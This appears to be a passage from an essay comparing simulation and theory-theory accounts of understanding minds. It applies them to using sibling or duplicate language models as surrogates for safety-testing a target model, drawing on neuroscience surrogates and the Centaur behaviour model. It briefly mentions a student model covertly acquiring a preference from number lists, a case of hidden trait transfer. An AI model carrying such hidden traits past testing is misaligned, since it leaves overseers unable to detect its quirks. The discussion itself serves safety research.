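- Researchers convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then showed them that the evidence for this was bogus. They went on believing it, and so did observers who had watched the whole procedure.

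Stich and Nichols argued that if we predicted people by using our own minds to simulate theirs, we should have foreseen all of this. Instead, a generation of psychologists deceived their volunteers, confident that explaining the trick afterwards would undo any false belief.

The lottery example is weaker than it looks. Stich asked his students to imagine and compare both situations, but each real buyer was in only one. Someone comparing the two may well think it silly to charge more for a ticket they chose. The students' simulation could therefore have worked properly but started from the wrong state, which would violate Goldman's second condition.

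An experiment with children is harder to explain in this way. Two children saw that a box contained only chocolate nuts. An experimenter then moved one nut from the box to a bag, out of sight of one child, and told that child about the move. Four-year-olds who didn't see the move worked out that the bag held a chocolate nut. But when the other child was the one who hadn't seen it, most four-year-olds said that the other child didn't know what was in the bag. The four-year-olds had the right information and could draw the right conclusion from it themselves, so a simulation should have succeeded. A theory theorist can say that they hadn't yet learned that people gain knowledge by inference.

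Stich and Nichols later gave up part of their argument. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they agreed with Heal that evidence that people's knowledge affects their predictions can't decide between the two accounts, because knowledge can affect simulations too. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), they also argued that "simulation" covers several processes, some of which clearly exist while others remain controversial. People probably use both methods, and the interesting question is which they use for which predictions.

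The pattern of errors in an AI model's forecasts can also suggest how it made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged its own solutions to a programming problem, apparently because it relied on a general view of how programmers work. A sibling model given the same problem would have written a solution, and any habits it shared with Opus would have shown up there, whether or not anyone knew about them. This is the main advantage of a process-driven surrogate for safety testing, because developers worry most about quirks that no theory covers.

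### Does owning a copy count as having a theory?

Goldman holds that a copy can predict without anyone holding a theory. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, shows that this depends on what counts as holding a theory. She imagines a person who carries a spare heart and experiments on it. To predict how someone's heart will respond to climbing three flights of stairs, this person gives the spare heart suitable inputs and sees it speed up to 120 beats a minute.

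According to a leading account of unconscious knowledge, people hold a theory if each of its statements corresponds to something inside them that plays the matching causal role. The spare heart seems to meet this condition. Its size, layout and springiness of muscle each affect a group of predictions, just as a statement in a textbook would. If illness changed one of these features, the predictions that depend on it would change together and the rest would stay the same. Heal concludes that the owner has an unconscious theory of the heart simply by having a heart to test. She calls this result unfortunate because it removes the difference between simulation and theory that philosophers had been arguing about.

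By this standard, a developer with a sibling model has a theory of the target, but someone can meet the standard without understanding the target. The owner of the spare heart might not know what a valve is, or even that hearts pump blood. Whether we say that the owner of a copy holds a theory therefore matters little here, since such a theory can be as opaque to its owner as the thing it describes.

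### Re-enacting someone's reasons

Heal's own view gives simulation a larger role. She argues that we can't think about other people's thoughts without also thinking about the subject of those thoughts. To work out what a banker will conclude about interest rates, for example, we have to think about interest rates. In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (2000), she suggests that when we say we can understand creatures with minds from the inside, we mean that we can rethink their thoughts and recreate their reasoning.

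Suppose a friend turns down a well-paid job abroad, and you know that her father is ill. If you imagine making the decision in her position, you conclude that she would refuse and also see a reason to refuse. You can tell that she might accept if her father recovered, or if the job were in the next town. On most philosophical accounts, this is a kind of understanding, because you grasp a reason and can work out what would happen if things were different.

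Re-enactment can also produce a false sense of understanding. The shoppers who preferred the garment on the right had no reason for it, and anyone who imagined choosing that garment for its quality would wrongly feel that they understood the choice. *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding.

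When a developer watches a sibling model, the sibling goes through the process and the developer sees the result without re-enacting anything. In Goldman's account of reading minds, a person simulates another's state, recognises that state in themselves and then attributes it to the other. The developer makes the attribution without having been in the state, so they don't gain the special insight that Heal describes.

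The developer could still gain understanding by following reasoning that a model writes out. That understanding would come from thinking the argument through, so the target's own reasoning would serve as well as a sibling model's. The developer would also need evidence that the written argument produced the answer. Some behaviour involves no reasoning that a person could re-enact, as when a student model comes to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers that would not persuade a person to prefer them. Being able to imagine oneself as a model is also no evidence that the model thinks like a person, since people can imaginatively put themselves in the place of a suspension bridge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks.

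### An exact duplicate

Scientists want more from a model than faithful reproduction, even though a perfect copy of a mind should be more useful than a similar one. As a reminder of this, Thompson cites Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, founders of cybernetics, who wrote in 1945 that "the best material model for a cat is another, or preferably the same cat". BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not* (2014) quotes the remark.

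Physical models are never exact copies of their targets. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel has the shape of the real car but not its material, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that even scale models are faithful only in some respects. A language model is an unusual target because anyone who has its weights can copy them exactly. Given the same input, random draws and computation, the copy will write the same words.

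With separate random draws, even an exact duplicate makes mistakes. If the target gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$, the chance that the duplicate gives the same answer on one try is $\sum_j p_j^2$. For a model that says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, this is

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46.$$

The duplicate's probabilities still match the target's exactly, so a developer can forecast the target's rates as precisely as they like by running the duplicate enough times.

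An exact copy of a model is as hard to understand as the model itself. It leaves no link uncertainty, meaning doubt about how well the copy represents the target, so whatever people still don't know must concern how the model works. Hubinger's claim that watching a similar model adds no understanding is therefore most convincing for an exact copy.

But a duplicate allows experiments that the original may not. When a patient takes a drug and recovers, doctors can't observe what would have happened to that patient without the drug. With two duplicates in the same state, a researcher can change one and leave the other alone. If $Y$ is the measured outcome and both runs use the same random draws, then

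$$\Delta = Y_{\text{changed}} - Y_{\text{unchanged}}$$

is the effect of the change in that individual case. The researcher can restart from the same state as often as necessary, and can make changes that would ruin the original or be too dangerous to try on it.

Copies make it easy to test ideas about the target, which is valuable, but researchers still have to come up with the ideas. A system with 100 parts has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of parts to switch off, and large language models have far more than 100 parts. Researchers can try only a few of these combinations, and they need a hypothesis to choose which.

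### Experiments on models of the visual cortex

Because nobody can duplicate a brain, neuroscientists train networks to predict recordings of brain activity, and these surrogates have attracted the same criticism as surrogates for AI models. Thompson describes a typical case in which researchers want to know whether the auditory system handles the timing and the frequencies of a sound separately or together. They can build a model for each possibility and compare the models' predictions. A network trained to classify sounds may predict the recordings better than either model, but it doesn't show which possibility is correct. Critics call this "replacing one black box with another", because scientists don't understand the network either.

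Experiments on the surrogate can reduce this problem. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at natural images, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron $i$ that they studied, they then searched for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the network's prediction of how strongly the neuron responds to image $x$, and the search keeps contrast within limits. They couldn't have run this search on a living mouse, because there are far too many possible images, but a network's own calculations show which small change to an image will raise the prediction.

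Walker and colleagues then showed the resulting images to the same mice. These images excited their target neurons more than the comparison images did. Many of the resulting images contained corners, checkerboards or curves, whereas in the standard account, which goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, these neurons respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle.

The network found images that nobody would have thought of trying. Scientists had to decide what to search for, check the results in the animals, and recognise that the images didn't fit the standard account. Neither the network nor the images showed why a neuron should prefer a corner, or what the animal uses that preference for.

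In 2025 another team, led by Eric Wang, trained a network on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. After a little training on a new mouse, the network predicted that mouse's responses, even to kinds of stimulus absent from its original training data, such as noise patterns. The team could also predict each neuron's anatomical type from what the network had learned about that neuron's activity. This suggested a connection between a neuron's function and its structure, but the team could confirm it only because anatomists had already mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope.

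Going back to the animals matters because a network fitted to recordings isn't a duplicate, and an experiment on it may reveal only how the network works. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter, gives an example from astronomy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' positions, which it did very accurately. When they fine-tuned the network to work out the forces between the bodies, its answers made no sense and implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. The network seemed to rely on a patchwork of local rules, so anyone who studied it to learn about gravity would have learned something false.

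The Transmitter contrasts such networks with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to describe a nerve impulse. The equations have four variables, and their main idea is that sodium enters the cell quickly and potassium leaves it more slowly. A student can simulate this in their head, but nobody can do that with a network fitted to the visual cortex. Some researchers now fit a second, more readable model to the network because, in the article's words, they need "scientific models of our scientific models".

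### A language model that predicts human choices

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a surrogate model of human behaviour. They fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicts human behaviour across a broad range of tasks, often better than models that psychologists designed for a particular task.

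Critics of Centaur doubt that it shows how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can repeat strings of digits far longer than anyone can remember. A model of human memory should fail where people fail, so this is good evidence that Centaur reaches some of its answers differently from people. The result doesn't show that Centaur's predictions are wrong for the kinds of choice it was trained on.

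Asano and colleagues point out that Psych-101 doesn't record the same person doing several different tasks, so Centaur has learned how people in general behave but not how one person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. They therefore collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people. Each person did tasks from two of four categories: learning which option pays best (bandit), weighing risks and delays (trade-off), finding patterns (structure) and dividing money or cooperating (social). They trained a new model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in another.

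The table shows how well several models predicted people's choices within a single task. The score is each model's average loss ($-\ln p$) on those choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Bandit | Trade-off | Structure | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training on human choices | 0.928 | 1.031 | 0.838 | 1.053 |
| Centaur | 0.861 | 1.069 | 0.856 | 1.043 |
| Cross-Centaur | 0.812 | 0.987 | 0.817 | 1.009 |

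Centaur was clearly better than Qwen, the ordinary language model, only on the bandit tasks, where it gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 42 per cent, compared with Qwen's 40 per cent. It did slightly worse than Qwen on the trade-off and structure tasks. Its training on millions of human choices therefore didn't carry over reliably to a new set of experiments. Cross-Centaur did best throughout, and also when it had to predict one task from another, though it had the advantage of training on this new collection. Its gains depended on being given the right person's record.

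Asano and colleagues also examined Cross-Centaur's activations and found that they encode each person's tendencies, which carry over between tasks. This goes beyond prediction, because it suggests that a person's behaviour in, say, a gambling task contains information about how they will treat others. But the researchers had to decide which tendencies to look for, and finding one in the activations doesn't explain why people have it.

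Binz and colleagues found a more direct way to get from Centaur to a theory that people can read. They took an experiment in which people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings, and had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, propose a strategy that people might be using. The strategy mispredicted some choices. Any theory will do that, because people are partly random, and a psychologist can waste a lot of time trying to explain noise. Centaur helped to separate the noise from the real failures. If it gave a choice the probability $q_C$ and the proposed strategy gave it $q_T$, then a large value of

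$$\ln q_C - \ln q_T$$

marks a choice that was predictable but that the strategy missed.

The researchers read these choices and noticed that people seemed to blend two rules that the strategy had applied one at a time. When they rewrote the strategy to blend the rules too, it predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did. They had used Centaur to identify which errors were worth explaining, but they had to find the explanation themselves. Once they had it, they no longer needed Centaur to predict choices in that experiment.
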